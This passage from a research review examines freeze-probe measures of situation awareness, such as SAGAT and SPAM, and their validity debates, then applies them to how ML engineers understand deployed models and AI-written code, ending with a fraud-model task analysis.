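In a laboratory study, Edgar and colleagues deliberately caused a loss of awareness. They had 64 people try to learn which abstract pictures belonged to a category, with feedback after each answer, and changed the category halfway through without telling them. Among the 45 who had learned the original category, actual awareness fell sharply and confidence fell slightly later. People who ended with a bias towards accepting information tended to recover, while those who ended with a bias towards rejecting it generally did not. The researchers chose these two groups after looking at the data, so the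 difference needs to be tested again. In a similar study with street photographs, confidence did not correlate significantly with actual awareness, even with feedback after every answer. Operators in a freeze probe normally get no such feedback, so their confidence is a poor substitute for their answers.

### Deciding what to ask and who knows the answer

*Evaluating situation awareness in the control room* criticises existing freeze probes for concentrating on parameter trends, because crews also need to know whether the plant's safety functions and main systems, such as coolant supply and emergency power, are working. The paper introduces a measure that has queries about these functions and systems. In a control room test, crews' overview of the safety functions and their overview of the main parameters changed differently during a scenario, so a score based only on trends could miss a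 loss of awareness that matters for safety.

Another group of researchers, also working with Halden, kept to parameters but chose the queries differently. Their Process Overview Measure covers the knowledge that operators gain from monitoring a plant. They based it on published observations of operators at work, so that the queries would match both how a plant behaves and how people keep track of it. A parameter change deserved a query only if it met these conditions:

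- Operators could observe it on their displays.
- It was detectable on a plot with a suitable scale.
- It was large compared with the variation in normal simulator runs.
- It reflected the parameter's predominant trend.
- For queries about the past or future, it took place within about three minutes.

Unlike Endsley's analysis for pilots, the measure covers only what the displays show, so it cannot detect when a display leaves out something important.

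The developers also noted that people recall what happened after a particular event more easily than what happened a quarter of an hour ago. They pointed out that "increasing" and "decreasing" cannot describe a single moment, because change takes time, so queries about the present need different answers from those about the past and future.

Process experts prepared the answer key. The simulator stores every value, but it takes judgement to decide whether a very slow rise in reactor power counts as an increase. Queries about the future are harder to score, because operators go on controlling the plant after the freeze. An operator may correctly expect a level to fall and then open a valve to prevent it, so the logged level will stay the same. The experimenters could let the simulation run on without the operators, but only at the end of a scenario, and an expert might still have to interpret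 the result.

The developers tried the measure in two experiments on full-scope simulators, which reproduce the whole plant. The two experiments used very different ways of running the plant. Scores differed significantly between the experimental conditions, and the differences agreed with other results. The developers judged the measure practical and the agreement between experts adequate.

Process experts who prepared answer keys during a full-scope experiment agreed only moderately with each other, even though the queries seemed straightforward. Agreement also varied between pairs of experts who had different amounts of exposure to the experiment, so knowing the plant was not enough to ensure consistent keys. Moderate agreement may be good enough for comparing average scores across many crews, since some of the errors will cancel out. It is a weaker basis for judging one operator, who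 could pass or fail depending on who prepared the key.

Even so, these methods could test people's awareness of a system with thousands of variables, because experts could agree on a short list of informative ones. A licensed crew from Loviisa reviewed SACRI item by item and concluded that it covered the key signs of change in a range of disturbances. This does not establish whether ML engineers could agree on such a list for a deployed model. Plant experts have an advantage because a plant is mostly closed to outside disturbances, although the tsunami at Fukushima showed that it is not completely closed.

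## How well freeze probes measure awareness

Awareness can't be observed directly, so researchers test freeze probes indirectly. They check whether scores change when awareness should change, such as when operators get a better display, and how well scores predict performance on the real task, which is called predictive validity. Endsley collected both kinds of evidence in a 2021 meta-analysis of 243 studies. The results favour SAGAT, the freeze probe Endsley invented, but other researchers dispute how Endsley reached some of them.

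### What Endsley's meta-analysis counted

Endsley defined a measure's sensitivity as the percentage of studies in which it detected an expected difference in awareness, such as between two displays or between novices and experts. SAGAT's sensitivity was 94%. Sensitivity was 73% for real-time probes, which question people while the task continues, and 64% for the Situation Present Assessment Method (SPAM), which does the same but also times the answers.

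The 94% comes from 64 studies that used SAGAT as Endsley recommends, with freezes during the task, enough participants and separate results for each level or query. *Measuring Situation Awareness*, a review of reviews published in January 2026, reports a sensitivity of 85.5% across all 152 SAGAT studies, which is probably the fairer figure to compare with SPAM's. SACRI, the control room version, had a sensitivity of 75%, but only four studies had tested it.

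Sensitivity in this sense does not account for false alarms. A measure that showed a difference in every study, whether or not there was one, would score 100%. *Statistical Significance Filtering Overestimates Effects and Impedes Falsification* (Bakdash, Marusich and colleagues, 2020) points out that a study could also count as a success because of a single significant result. With ten independent queries, the probability of getting at least one such result by chance alone is about 40%.

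Bakdash and colleagues mainly criticise the evidence on performance. Endsley and Sasangohar (2025), in *Human factors and ergonomics*, cite Endsley's meta-analysis as showing that objective measures of awareness predicted performance in 89% of studies, with a mean correlation of 0.46. The correlations were similar for SAGAT (0.46) and SPAM (0.41). But Endsley gave a paper the full score if at least one of its correlations was significant, and excluded every clearly non-significant correlation from the averages.

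Selecting results in this way guarantees a high average. In a study with 24 participants, the median size, a correlation had to reach about 0.27 to be included in the average. Most papers also tested several correlations, which gave them more chances of a significant result. If the true correlation is 0.29, a study of 24 people that tests three correlations has a 79% chance of at least one significant result.

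When Bakdash and colleagues went back to 38 of the papers and included all 241 correlations with reported values, the mean fell from 0.46 to 0.29. Even that may be too high, because 14 of the papers had tested another 139 correlations without reporting their values. *The validity of situation awareness for performance* (2022), a broader meta-analysis by Bakdash, Marusich and colleagues, covered 678 correlations from 77 papers. The mean was 0.26, and individual results could plausibly fall between −0.15 and 0.60.

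Endsley and Sasangohar reply that this research does not account for which aspects of awareness are logically linked to which aspects of performance. They have a point, because a fighter pilot's knowledge of the fuel level has little to do with how well the pilot aims, and including many such pairs would lower the average correlation. But researchers need to decide which pairs are relevant before they see the results. If they keep only the significant positive correlations, they will get a positive average even when awareness has no connection with performance.

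Results vary widely between studies. In one driving simulator study listed by de Winter and colleagues, freeze scores had a correlation of 0.44 with avoiding crashes among 190 people. Its scores were unusually reliable because each person's results were averaged over at least 84 trials. A study of 42 people controlling missiles and another of 36 control room operators found no significant correlation. Some of the high correlations may be inflated because the freeze probe and the performance test overlap. For example, asking a driver what will happen next on the road is very similar to testing how well they anticipate hazards.

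Overall, the evidence suggests a real but modest link between awareness and performance. *Antecedents and outcome of situation awareness* (2026), a meta-analysis of 87 studies, found a moderate positive association. *Measuring Situation Awareness* compares 38 measures and recommends SAGAT as the best current practice. All the evidence it found for SAGAT's validity came from Endsley's own reviews, but these cover more than 200 studies by many researchers.

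According to the same review, SAGAT is unsuitable for many real settings because freezes interrupt work, and each new job needs its own queries. Experts have to choose the queries, so a good record in aviation does not guarantee that a new set of queries will work. The queries in published studies may also be better than those that people write for everyday use.

### Objections to stopping the task

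De Winter and colleagues list six problems with freeze probes, one of which is that people forget things while answering. In a study they cite, participants forgot some of the positions of cars in the 14 seconds it took to report them. Endsley's fighter pilots, by contrast, showed no increase in errors over several minutes. People may forget the positions of cars in moving traffic faster than pilots forget their heading or fuel, so test designers should not assume that people remember every kind of information for equally long.

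A freeze may also affect how people perform afterwards. De Winter and colleagues cite an experiment by McGowan and Banbury in which SAGAT interruptions worsened performance. Endsley's meta-analysis reported no harm to performance or workload in any of the 11 studies that looked for it. But these studies, like Endsley's early experiments, may have been too small to detect moderate harm.

De Winter and colleagues also object that answering queries in front of a blank screen is unlike the experience of being aware of a situation. This objection matters less for a test of knowledge, because a person's answers can still be right or wrong when the screen is blank.

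A more serious problem is that people act on information they cannot report. An experienced driver changes gear without thinking about it, and might not be able to say afterwards which gear the car was in. Endsley replies that long-term memory and fixed answer options help people retrieve such information, and that people remember more when they expect queries. De Winter and colleagues say these claims need more research. If expecting a query makes people memorise more than usual, the test will overestimate what they know during ordinary work.

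With three freezes in a 25-minute task, researchers cannot tell exactly when someone lost track of the situation, or why. Because the freezes are randomly timed, they can still estimate average awareness over many people and freezes. That average is enough to compare two displays, but it is little help in investigating one operator's mistake.

### An experiment with six dials

De Winter and colleagues tested a freeze probe against eye tracking. They showed 86 students seven 90-second videos of six dials and asked them to press the space bar whenever a pointer crossed a marked line. The pointers moved at random, some faster than others. After each video the screen went blank, and the students drew where each pointer had been. The researchers counted an answer as right if it was on the correct side of the line, so guessing would score about 50%.

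The students' average freeze score was 57.7%. They were also asked which dial they would respond to next, and were right 17.1% of the time, compared with 16.7% expected from guessing. Their freeze scores correlated only weakly with the proportion of crossings they detected (r = 0.20). A score based on whether they were looking at the right dial at the time of each crossing correlated much more strongly with detection (r = 0.78). De Winter and colleagues concluded that eye movements were the more effective measure of awareness.

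The eye-tracking score had an advantage in this comparison because the researchers calculated it from the same crossings as the performance score, with the same half-second margin. Students pressed the space bar for 61% of the crossings on dials they were looking at and for 28% of the others, so the two scores were bound to be related. The freeze queries concerned a single moment at the end of each video, after the crossings had happened. De Winter and colleagues acknowledge that researchers still need to test whether eye movements can predict later performance.

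Most of the variation in the freeze scores was probably due to chance. Each student gave 42 answers. If every answer had a 57.7% chance of being right, luck alone would give the scores a standard deviation of about 7.6 percentage points, compared with the actual 8.6. By this estimate, luck explains nearly four-fifths of the variance between students. Even if awareness predicted performance perfectly, scores this unreliable would be expected to correlate with performance at no more than about 0.46. This probe therefore revealed little about how the students differed, though a longer or better one might reveal more.

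Meaningless dials may also be an unfair test. De Winter and colleagues argue that the task captures the essence of supervising an automated system, because the students had to monitor instruments and notice anomalies. But an aircraft's altitude, speed and engine power affect each other, and a pilot can remember them together as a descent that is too steep. The students had no such situation to understand and could predict very little, so the test left out most of Levels 2 and 3.

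De Winter and colleagues accept that people would probably score higher on an interactive, meaningful task. Their experiment is good evidence that people retain little from watching unrelated readings, but weak evidence about experts who understand how the readings are connected. An ML engineer looking over dozens of unfamiliar charts might be more like the students than like an experienced pilot.

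### Information that people leave in their displays

The sixth objection comes from research on situated cognition, which studies how people use their surroundings to help them think. A skilled operator may have no reason to memorise an altitude that is always on the screen. CSULB's *A Situated Approach to Situation Awareness (SA)*, a summary of work by Chiappe and colleagues, describes operators as storing a general outline of the scene and relying on their displays for the details, which saves them the effort of remembering and processing everything.

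If operators rely partly on their displays instead of memory, blanking the screens removes part of what they normally use. Someone who could have found the altitude in half a second gets the same mark as someone who did not realise it mattered. The test would then mainly measure memory, and a good display could even produce lower scores than a poor one because people trust it enough not to memorise the information.

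A low score on SAGAT, a freeze-probe test, may not mean poor awareness. In a study described by de Winter and colleagues, Walker and colleagues compared people who were planning together from different places by voice alone, by video or through a data link. SAGAT scores fell as the means of communication became richer, so an experimenter who relied on them would have recommended voice alone. Stanton and colleagues explain that people had less to remember when the equipment held more of the information. The richer media might also have distracted people, and an experimenter cannot tell from the SAGAT scores which explanation is right.

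*Situation Awareness Misconceptions and Misunderstandings* (Endsley, 2015) reviews the situated approach and other alternatives, and argues that critics of the three-level model have misunderstood it. There is also a practical argument for hiding the displays. Operators look something up only if they realise they need to, and the crew of Asiana flight 214, for example, did not realise that the autothrottle mode had changed.

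Displays also seldom show what the facts mean or what will happen next, so operators have to work these out themselves. The situated objection is therefore strongest for Level 1 queries about exact values. SACRI avoids part of the problem by asking about trends, although operators may also rely on the screen for trends instead of remembering them.

### SPAM as an alternative

SPAM lets people keep using their displays. Durso and colleagues developed it for air traffic controllers, as Salmon, Stanton and colleagues explain in *Measuring Situation Awareness in Complex Systems*. The experimenter telephones the controller while the traffic keeps moving and asks, for example, which of two aircraft is higher. The time the controller takes to pick up the telephone indicates workload, and the time they then take to answer the question correctly indicates awareness. A controller who remembers the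 altitudes should answer quickly, and one who knows where to find them should need only slightly longer. A controller who has lost track of the traffic will have to search for them, which should take longer still.

SPAM avoids blanking the screens, but people have to answer while they are working. Endsley's meta-analysis reported that it harmed performance or increased workload in six of 15 studies, although *Measuring Situation Awareness* cites a construction study that found it less intrusive than SAGAT. SPAM scores can also be related to workload, so a slow answer may come from someone who is busy rather than unaware. People may put off a query until their work is quieter, so the test can miss the periods when awareness is most likely to suffer. A query can also alert them to something they had overlooked while they still have time to act on it.

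### Comparisons with other measures

Salmon and colleagues compared a freeze probe with two methods used after a task. Twenty students played a military commander and marked buildings, roads and hazards on a map as reports came in from simulated agents in the field. During the task, they answered 24 queries modelled on SAGAT. Afterwards they completed the Situation Awareness Rating Technique (SART), a questionnaire on which people rate factors such as the situation's complexity and their own concentration. They were also interviewed about their decisions, and the researchers compared what each student knew with an expert's account.

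No two of the three methods correlated significantly. Only the freeze probe correlated with the accuracy of the students' maps (0.66). Salmon and colleagues concluded that the methods measured different things, which is plausible, since SART has no questions about the buildings or hazards. But with 20 people a correlation has to reach about 0.44 to be significant, so the methods could still be moderately related.

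The correlation with accuracy is encouraging, but with so few people the true figure could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.3 to 0.85. The queries about buildings and fires also covered much the same facts as the map, so a correlation is not surprising. The study provides almost no evidence about projection, because no student answered more than one Level 3 query correctly.

Eye tracking avoids interruptions and gives a continuous record, which would help researchers find when an operator lost track of the situation. But it shows only where people look, and drivers sometimes look straight at a hazard without noticing it. *Measuring Situation Awareness* cites ten studies that used both eye tracking and SAGAT or one of its variants. Only four found a significant correlation between freeze scores and any measure of eye movement.

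Brain activity is another possible measure of awareness. *Physiological measurement of situation awareness*, which Endsley co-authored, reports that an index of mental engagement predicted SAGAT scores in 29 people, even after allowing for workload, task difficulty and performance. The index came from electroencephalography (EEG), which records electrical activity at the scalp. A second technique, which uses light to track blood oxygen in the brain, showed no correlation with awareness. EEG could be useful where nobody can freeze the task, but an engagement index cannot show which facts a person has wrong. An index validated against SAGAT would also share any faults in SAGAT.

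### Comparing conditions and certifying people

Participants in the EEG study scored about half as well on SAGAT when monitoring automation as when doing the task themselves. The same people took part in both conditions, so differences in general ability cannot explain the result. The study is therefore good evidence that freeze scores respond to a person's situation.

General ability is a bigger problem when researchers compare one person with another. De Winter and colleagues cite an air traffic control study in which Durso and colleagues predicted the performance of 89 participants from a range of cognitive and other tests. Adding SAGAT scores improved the predictions too little to be worth including them. People who are good at remembering and reasoning may do well both on SAGAT and at the job.

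That result does not show that SAGAT measures only ability. The researchers entered the other tests first, so any predictive power those tests shared with SAGAT was attributed to them. Endsley's meta-analysis also found no support for a relationship between SAGAT scores and working memory. But an employer predicting which candidates will perform well may learn little from a freeze probe beyond what ordinary cognitive tests would show.

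An individual score also contains a lot of random error. Someone who can answer 70% of a large query bank could easily score anywhere from about 50% to 90% on a sample of 24 queries. Most of this error cancels out when researchers compare averages across many people, but there is little evidence that individual scores are consistent enough to rely on. *Measuring Situation Awareness* cites a study of nursing students in which the internal consistency of SAGAT ranged from 0.37 to 0.72, while researchers usually look for at least 0.7.

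Even a consistent score would be a weak predictor of a particular person's performance. If the correlation with performance is 0.26, the average that Bakdash and colleagues found, and both sets of scores follow a normal distribution, a person with above-average awareness would have about a 58% chance of above-average performance, compared with 50% if the test were useless. At Endsley's figure of 0.46, the chance would be about 65%, which is still not a good enough basis for certifying someone to run a system.

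Researchers have better grounds for using freeze probes to compare displays, training or levels of automation, preferably with the same people in every condition. But if one condition lets people leave more information on the screen, their scores may be lower only because they had less to remember. Also measuring performance would help researchers detect this, as would asking more questions about what the facts mean and what will happen next.

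## What is known about how well practitioners understand their models

Nobody appears to have published a freeze-probe test of ML engineers on a model they run. Studies of how engineers look after deployed models tend to use interviews and surveys. For example, *Monitoring Machine Learning Systems in Production* (2026), a review of research and practitioners' writing, includes the interviews by Shankar and colleagues among its sources. Interviews can show what engineers find difficult, but not whether their beliefs about a model are true at a given moment.

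Some indirect evidence comes from freeze probes given to people who work alongside AI systems, and from tests of data scientists' beliefs about trained models. In 2026, several groups also tested how well people understand code that AI has written for them. No one in these studies answered questions about a deployed model of their own.

### Freeze probes with AI teammates

Researchers already use SAGAT with autonomous systems. *A Study on Human-Swarm Interaction* (2025) applies both SAGAT and the self-rating questionnaire SART to people who work with robot swarms. In a more relevant study, *The Utility of Explainable AI in Ad Hoc Human-Machine Teaming* (2022), Paleja, Ghuy and colleagues tested whether explanations of an AI teammate's decisions make people more aware of what it is doing.

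The teammate was a simulated robot in the video game Minecraft, which gathered materials and made parts for a house. Each of 48 people watched about ten minutes of play under each of three conditions. They saw no explanation, a short phrase giving the robot's current decision, or a diagram of the decision tree it was following. Every two minutes the game stopped, the display went blank, and they answered three multiple-choice queries at each level of awareness:

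- Level 1 queries asked about the current state and actions of the robot and the human player.
- Level 2 queries asked what the robot was currently able to do and which facts its decisions depended on.
- Level 3 queries asked what the robot would do next, what it would do in different circumstances, and what would have to change for it to do something useful.

The explanations made no significant difference at Level 1, where people could already see what both players were doing. Both explanations raised Level 2 scores, and the diagram also raised Level 3 scores (F(2, 94) = 4.01, p < 0.05).

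This is good evidence that a freeze probe can measure what people know about an AI system's decisions, but the system was unusually simple. Each decision tree had only four possible outcomes, so the researchers could find the right answer to a "what if" question by following the branches. The diagram also showed people some of the answers until the screen went blank, so their higher scores partly reflect how well they could read and remember it. The freezes came at regular intervals, so people could prepare for them.

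In a second experiment, 30 people built the house together with the robot. The 13 slower players finished sooner with the short phrase than with no explanation, but the diagram did not help them. The 17 faster players took longer with an explanation. Paleja and colleagues suggest that the explanation took more of these players' attention than it was worth. They did not measure awareness in this experiment, and they divided the players into groups only after seeing how fast each built the house alone. Still, a dashboard that raises scores on a freeze probe might slow down an experienced engineer.

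Some knowledge about an AI system is harder to turn into queries. In *An Information Bottleneck Characterization of the Understanding-Workload Tradeoff in Human-Centered Explainable AI*, Sanneman, Tucker and Shah (2023) argue that a method like SAGAT suits research on explanations because it has been validated, unlike most other measures of how well people understand AI. But they say it is still unclear how to ask about something as abstract as a reward function, the formula that scores the situations an AI agent can reach and so determines what it tries to do. This formula is often a weighted sum of a situation's relevant features.

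Sanneman and colleagues measured people's understanding of a reward function in two ways, one for the features that earn a reward and one for the behaviour that the reward leads to. When the task involved an agent moving around a grid, both scores were higher for explanations that allowed more accurate predictions of the reward. When the agent was collecting coloured samples, only the features score was higher for such explanations. An experimenter could therefore reach different conclusions about the same explanation depending on the measure they chose.

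A reward function usually stays the same while a system runs, so knowledge of it is part of a person's mental model of the system. But if a model keeps training while in use, as Cursor's coding model does, its engineer also needs to know what it is currently learning from the reward.

### Reading charts of a trained model

The people in those experiments were users or teammates of an AI system, but Kaur, Nori and colleagues (2020), in *Interpreting Interpretability*, tested data scientists. They gave 11 people at a large technology company a US census dataset, one of two popular tools that chart how a model uses its inputs, and a model trained on the dataset to predict whether a person earned more than $50,000 a year.

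Kaur and colleagues planted faults in the data so that they would know the correct answer. For example, they changed the age to 38 for a tenth of the high earners, as if someone had filled in missing values with the average. The model's predictions therefore jumped at age 38, and the jump was visible on the chart for age.

Only four of the 11 questioned the jump. One of the others remarked, "Not sure why, but the explanation clearly shows it." Three people noticed that two inputs contained the same information, three noticed that the bands for working hours were arbitrary, and one noticed that federal employees appeared under three different names. Together they found 11 of a possible 44 faults, even though the researchers gave credit for any sign of confusion or suspicion. They did better on more general questions. Ten doubted that a model trained on 1994 data would work well today.

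Kaur and colleagues then surveyed 197 people with ML experience, using the same data, models and tools. On charts that explained a single prediction, 5.6% accurately described the score axis, and 1.9% did so for each of the other two types of chart. About half did not understand the axes at all. For some participants, the researchers had rearranged the input names so that the least important inputs appeared to matter most. These participants had less confidence in the model but were no less willing to deploy it. About two-thirds of all participants rated the model as closer to ready for deployment than not.

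In the survey, people with more ML experience read the charts more accurately and were more cautious about deployment. This suggests that practice helps, but it could also be that more careful people stay in the field longer.

These results are better evidence of how people inspect an unfamiliar model than of how well they know their own. Most of the 11 data scientists had never worked with the census data and were only moderately familiar with the tools. An engineer who has run a model for a year may immediately recognize that a jump at age 38 is wrong. The results are also several years old and concern models with about a dozen named inputs. But they do show that a practitioner can see a sign of trouble on a chart and explain it away, which is a failure at Level 2.

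### Knowing where a model fails

Engineers need to know which slices of data a model handles badly. Slice-discovery tools help by grouping the model's errors so that a person can work out what they have in common. In *Where Does My Model Underperform?*, Johnson, Cabrera and colleagues (2023) tested whether the conclusions people drew were right. They point out that an earlier study, which asked data scientists in industry to draw such conclusions, did not check them.

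Fifteen computer science students with some ML training each looked at 12 groups of photographs. In each group, a model had often failed to detect a particular object, such as a train or broccoli. The students wrote down what kind of photograph they thought the model had trouble with. All three students who saw one of the groups concluded that the model had trouble with broccoli on pizza.

The researchers then searched for other photographs that matched each description and measured the model's accuracy on them. They counted a description as correct if the model was at least 20 percentage points less accurate on these photographs than on photographs of the object in general. They found enough matching photographs to check 136 of the 180 descriptions, and 51% of those were correct. The share was 73% when students used the better of the two tools tested, and 35% when they saw a random selection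 of the model's errors, which is closer to how an engineer might work without such a tool.

Descriptions that seemed to fit were not much more likely to be right. Those that matched at least 15 of the 20 photographs in a group were correct only 60% of the time. A tool that selects errors can make a model seem to fail on a whole category when it fails on only a few examples. The three students who looked at each group all gave equivalent descriptions for only a quarter of the groups that the tools produced.

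Johnson and colleagues' marking was imprecise. They accepted as few as 15 matching photographs, and with 15 the standard error of a measured accuracy can be as high as 13 percentage points, so they probably marked some descriptions near the 20-point limit wrongly. The overall result is more reliable than any single mark, and the three methods stayed in the same order when the researchers changed the limit.

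In *What Did My AI Learn?*, Cabrera, Ribeiro and colleagues treat developing a mental model of an AI system as a form of sensemaking, in which people organise scattered observations into an explanation. They designed a tool to support this process and watched ten data scientists think aloud while using it to choose between image-captioning models. The tool's steps matched the way participants reasoned, and the participants discovered and checked a variety of model behaviours. The study helps explain how people arrive at their beliefs about a model, but it does not measure how many of those beliefs are correct.

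Asking people to predict a model's outputs tests their beliefs more directly. Kaur and colleagues describe an experiment in which Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues found that people could more easily predict the output of a model with fewer inputs. Showing people how a model worked did not affect their willingness to follow its predictions, and too much detail could lead them to follow the model when it was wrong. The students' descriptions in Johnson and colleagues' study were also predictions, because they implied that the model would do badly on photographs the students had not seen. Both kinds of test could supply Level 3 queries for a deployed model. But a chat assistant, unlike an image detector that either finds the broccoli or doesn't, can respond to the same request in many acceptable ways.

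### Understanding code that AI wrote

Engineers increasingly review code written by AI agents instead of writing it themselves, which gives them fewer chances to learn how the code works. Balepur, Baumler and colleagues (2026), in *(Im)Paired Programming*, studied this effect in 54 computer science students who built a web game similar to tic-tac-toe. Half used an agent that edited their files directly. The others used a chatbot that gave only short, general examples, so they had to write most of the code themselves.

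Afterwards, the students answered 12 questions about their own code. The researchers had not told them to expect questions, and showed them only the pieces of code that a question required. In both respects the test resembled a freeze probe, although it came after the task instead of interrupting it. The students' average scores were:

| Type of question | Agent users | Chatbot users |
|---|---|---|
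| Select the names that appear in the code | 70% | 79% |
| Choose their own code from two equivalent pieces | 59% | 96% |
| Say what a piece of code is for | 63% | 86% |
| Predict what would happen if the code changed | 74% | 75% |

When asked which of two pieces of code was their own, the agent users scored barely above the 50% that guessing would give. That alone may not matter, because the two pieces did the same thing. Their lower scores on questions about the code's purpose are more worrying. They predicted the effects of changes as well as the chatbot users did, though Balepur and colleagues suggest these questions may have been too easy.

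An employer who saw only the students' work would have had no reason to suspect this difference in understanding. Agent users' programs met more of the requirements, and beginners with an agent produced programs as accurate as those of more skilled students, even though they understood their programs less well. When both groups then had to add features without the agent, they did about equally well. The researchers' analysis suggests that the agent users' better starting code made up for their weaker knowledge of it.

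Oertel, Klünder and Hebig (2026), in *The Comprehension Gap in LLM-Assisted Software Development*, compared how well the same 35 people, a mix of students, academic staff and professional developers, understood different code. Each participant wrote one short program alone, produced another with a chat assistant, and only read the description of a third. The researchers then planted four errors in each of the participant's two programs and five in a ready-made version of the third, and asked the participant to find them.

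On average, participants found 88.5% of the errors in the program they had written alone, 80% in the one they had produced with the assistant, and 67% in the one they had never seen. Adjusted for differences between people and tasks, the time to find each error was about 33, 42 and 87 seconds, respectively. The difference in time between self-written and assisted code was only just significant (p = 0.043).

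The participants could see the code throughout and the researchers timed their search for errors, so this test is closer to SPAM than to SAGAT. Even so, participants said they found 59% of the errors in their self-written code because they remembered the original, compared with 34% in the assisted code. So some of the advantage of writing code alone may come from remembering the text rather than from a better understanding of how the code works.

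The loss was also small compared with the time saved. The assistant reduced average programming time from about 25 minutes to 15, and participants then needed only half a minute longer to search the code for errors. But each program was very short, and some participants expected the gap to grow with larger ones. Oertel and colleagues cite two other experiments, with mixed results. In one, developers who learned to use a new software library with AI assistance scored lower on a quiz. The other, with only 21 people, found no major difference in comprehension.

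### Faults that pass the checks

A fault is hardest to notice when everything appears to work. In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) asked 36 people to complete six short programming tasks with a coding agent. The agent's code was correct in two tasks, failed the automatic checks in two, and had a silent defect in the other two, where it passed the checks but was wrong. The researchers had told participants that passing the checks did not guarantee that the code met every requirement.

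One silent defect was that a program for adding up a customer's charges ignored refunds instead of subtracting them. Running the supplied example again would not reveal this, but anyone who entered a charge and an equal refund would see that the balance was not zero.

Participants corrected 28 of the 71 silent defects with usable results, or 39%. Dissanayake and colleagues found that participants nearly always did something beyond running the compulsory checks, but often it was too general to help, such as asking the agent to check its own work. In 34 of the 43 failures, participants never produced evidence that could have exposed the defect. In five they produced the evidence but did not recognise what it meant, and in four they recognised the defect but failed to correct it. Most of the failures were at Level 1 of situation awareness, and a few were at Level 2.

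Participants' confidence was a poor guide to whether they had missed a defect. In 34 of the 43 failures, they rated their confidence that the program met the requirements at 4 or 5 out of 5. Average confidence was only slightly lower for missed defects than for corrected ones (4.12 against 4.30 in the first half of the session, and 3.94 against 4.22 in the second). Learning between the halves how their first three programs had done did not significantly reduce participants' confidence. Their ratings of how thoroughly they had checked the code were a better guide. People who caught one silent defect and missed the other rated themselves almost a point more thorough, on average, on the task where they caught it.

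Participants corrected 75% of the defects in the billing program but only 8% of those in another task, so the overall figure depends heavily on which defects the researchers chose. The same would be true of a test of ML engineers that used planted faults.

A visible failure may make people more careful, but perhaps not for long. Participants corrected 12 of 24 silent defects that came right after a task with failed checks. When a task with correct code came in between, they corrected 1 of 11. The second group had only six people, and Dissanayake and colleagues treat the result as suggestive. If it holds for ML engineers, a freeze probe soon after an alert would overestimate how closely they usually watch a model.

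### When people can judge their own understanding

The three 2026 experiments give conflicting evidence on whether people know how well they understand something. Balepur and colleagues found that students' ratings of their understanding explained about a third of the variation in their scores. Part of this match may reflect a difference between groups, since students who used agents scored lower and rated themselves lower than the other students. In Oertel and colleagues' experiment, people who rated their understanding of a program one point higher on a five-point scale found errors about 20% faster (p = 0.041). But in Dissanayake and colleagues' experiment, people remained confident in programs that were wrong.

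The difference may lie in what people were rating. People who don't understand a program often feel confused and can report it, but someone who has overlooked a particular defect has nothing to feel confused about. Kaur and colleagues' results fit this explanation. In their survey, confidence in understanding the charts correlated with accuracy in reading them (r = 0.49). Yet the 11 data scientists who missed most of the planted faults still rated their understanding of the charts at 5.6 out of 7. This explanation needs a direct test, because the studies also differed in their tasks, participants and rating scales.

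If this is right, an ML engineer could judge their general understanding of their model fairly well and still not know that someone changed its prompt an hour ago. Asking engineers to rate themselves might then be a reasonable way to decide who needs training, but it would be a poor way to find out who doesn't know the model's current state.

### From code to models

A competent programmer can work out what a short program will do by reading it, but even an engineer who wrote every line of a model's training program has to observe the model to learn how it behaves. An engineer can also know that behaviour well without being able to explain what produces it, much as Balepur and colleagues' agent users could predict the effects of changes to code they barely recognised. A low score on questions about code would therefore not show that an engineer was unaware of what the model was doing.

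The experiments apply more directly to the parts of a deployed model that are ordinary code, such as the program that prepares its inputs. An engineer who approves an agent's edit to that program because the tests pass is in much the same position as the people who missed the silent defects. The consequences may be harder to see, because a small error in preparing the inputs can make the model less accurate without causing a visible failure.

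The tests of data scientists and programmers all used something that stayed the same while people examined it, such as a trained model or a finished program, so they could not detect whether someone's knowledge had gone out of date. An engineer who understood a fraud model thoroughly on Monday but missed a change to its settings on Tuesday could still do well on any of these tests on Wednesday.

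## Writing the queries and choosing when to freeze

Suppose a bank's model gives every card payment a fraud score. Payments that score above a threshold become alerts, which a team of reviewers investigates. One engineer at a time is on call for the model. To find out what that engineer knows about the model's current state, a test designer must write queries and choose suitable moments to ask them.

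### What an on-call engineer decides

The queries should come from a task analysis of the job, and existing research supplies much of the material. The engineers Shankar and colleagues interviewed were typically on call for one or two weeks at a time. They opened a ticket for each complaint or failure, and at the end of the shift they reported the major problems and how they had fixed them. Some teams could switch to a fallback model, an older or simpler version, while they looked for the cause. Most alerts needed no immediate response (one engineer put the share at 90%), so much of the work was deciding whether to act.

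Degen, Min and Nagaraja (2025), in *How to explain it to data scientists?*, analysed the work of data scientists at Siemens. They divide model maintenance into three steps: identifying a symptom (such as accuracy below an agreed limit), finding its most likely cause, and choosing a response. These steps roughly match the levels of situation awareness. Noticing a symptom takes Level 1 awareness, explaining it takes Level 2, and choosing a response requires projecting what each option would do.

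The Siemens analysis is only a starting point for queries. It came from two experienced data scientists, who assumed a future system that would suggest causes and responses itself. Degen and colleagues then asked 12 others, only seven of whom had maintained a model, to review diagrams of the information a data scientist would need. One reviewer wanted the system to identify recurring symptoms, such as an accuracy score that falls every Monday between 6 and 9 a.m. An engineer who knows this pattern will worry less about a Monday-morning dip than about one on Thursday.

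Leest, Gerostathopoulos and colleagues (2025), in *Monitoring and Observability of Machine Learning Systems*, asked 37 practitioners in seven focus groups what information they use to monitor models. Six of the groups reported faulty or missing data, the main kind of failure. Participants could easily see that a measure had changed but often could not tell whether it mattered. Some asked business analysts whether an outside event, such as a marketing campaign, explained the change. The engineer therefore needs to know about some events outside the model and its pipeline.

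For the fraud model, these studies suggest a first draft of the task analysis:

| Decision | Level 1: facts | Level 2: meaning | Level 3: projection |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Roll back to an earlier version** | Which versions are live, and what else changed recently | Whether the fault began with the new version | Whether the old version would do better on current payments |
| **Retrain** | How recent the training data is | Whether a change in payments is temporary or lasting | Whether accuracy will keep falling until the next scheduled retraining |
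| **Change the threshold** | The current threshold, the number of alerts and the length of the review queue | Which customers the extra alerts concern, and how many are false | How many alerts and missed frauds a new threshold would produce |
| **Escalate to another team** | Which data sources are late or incomplete | Whether the cause lies in another team's system | How much harm the fault will do before anyone fixes it |

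The distinction between temporary and lasting changes comes from a problem that one focus group described to Leest and colleagues. A temporary event had affected the training data, so the retrained model learned a pattern that soon disappeared, and its performance fell.

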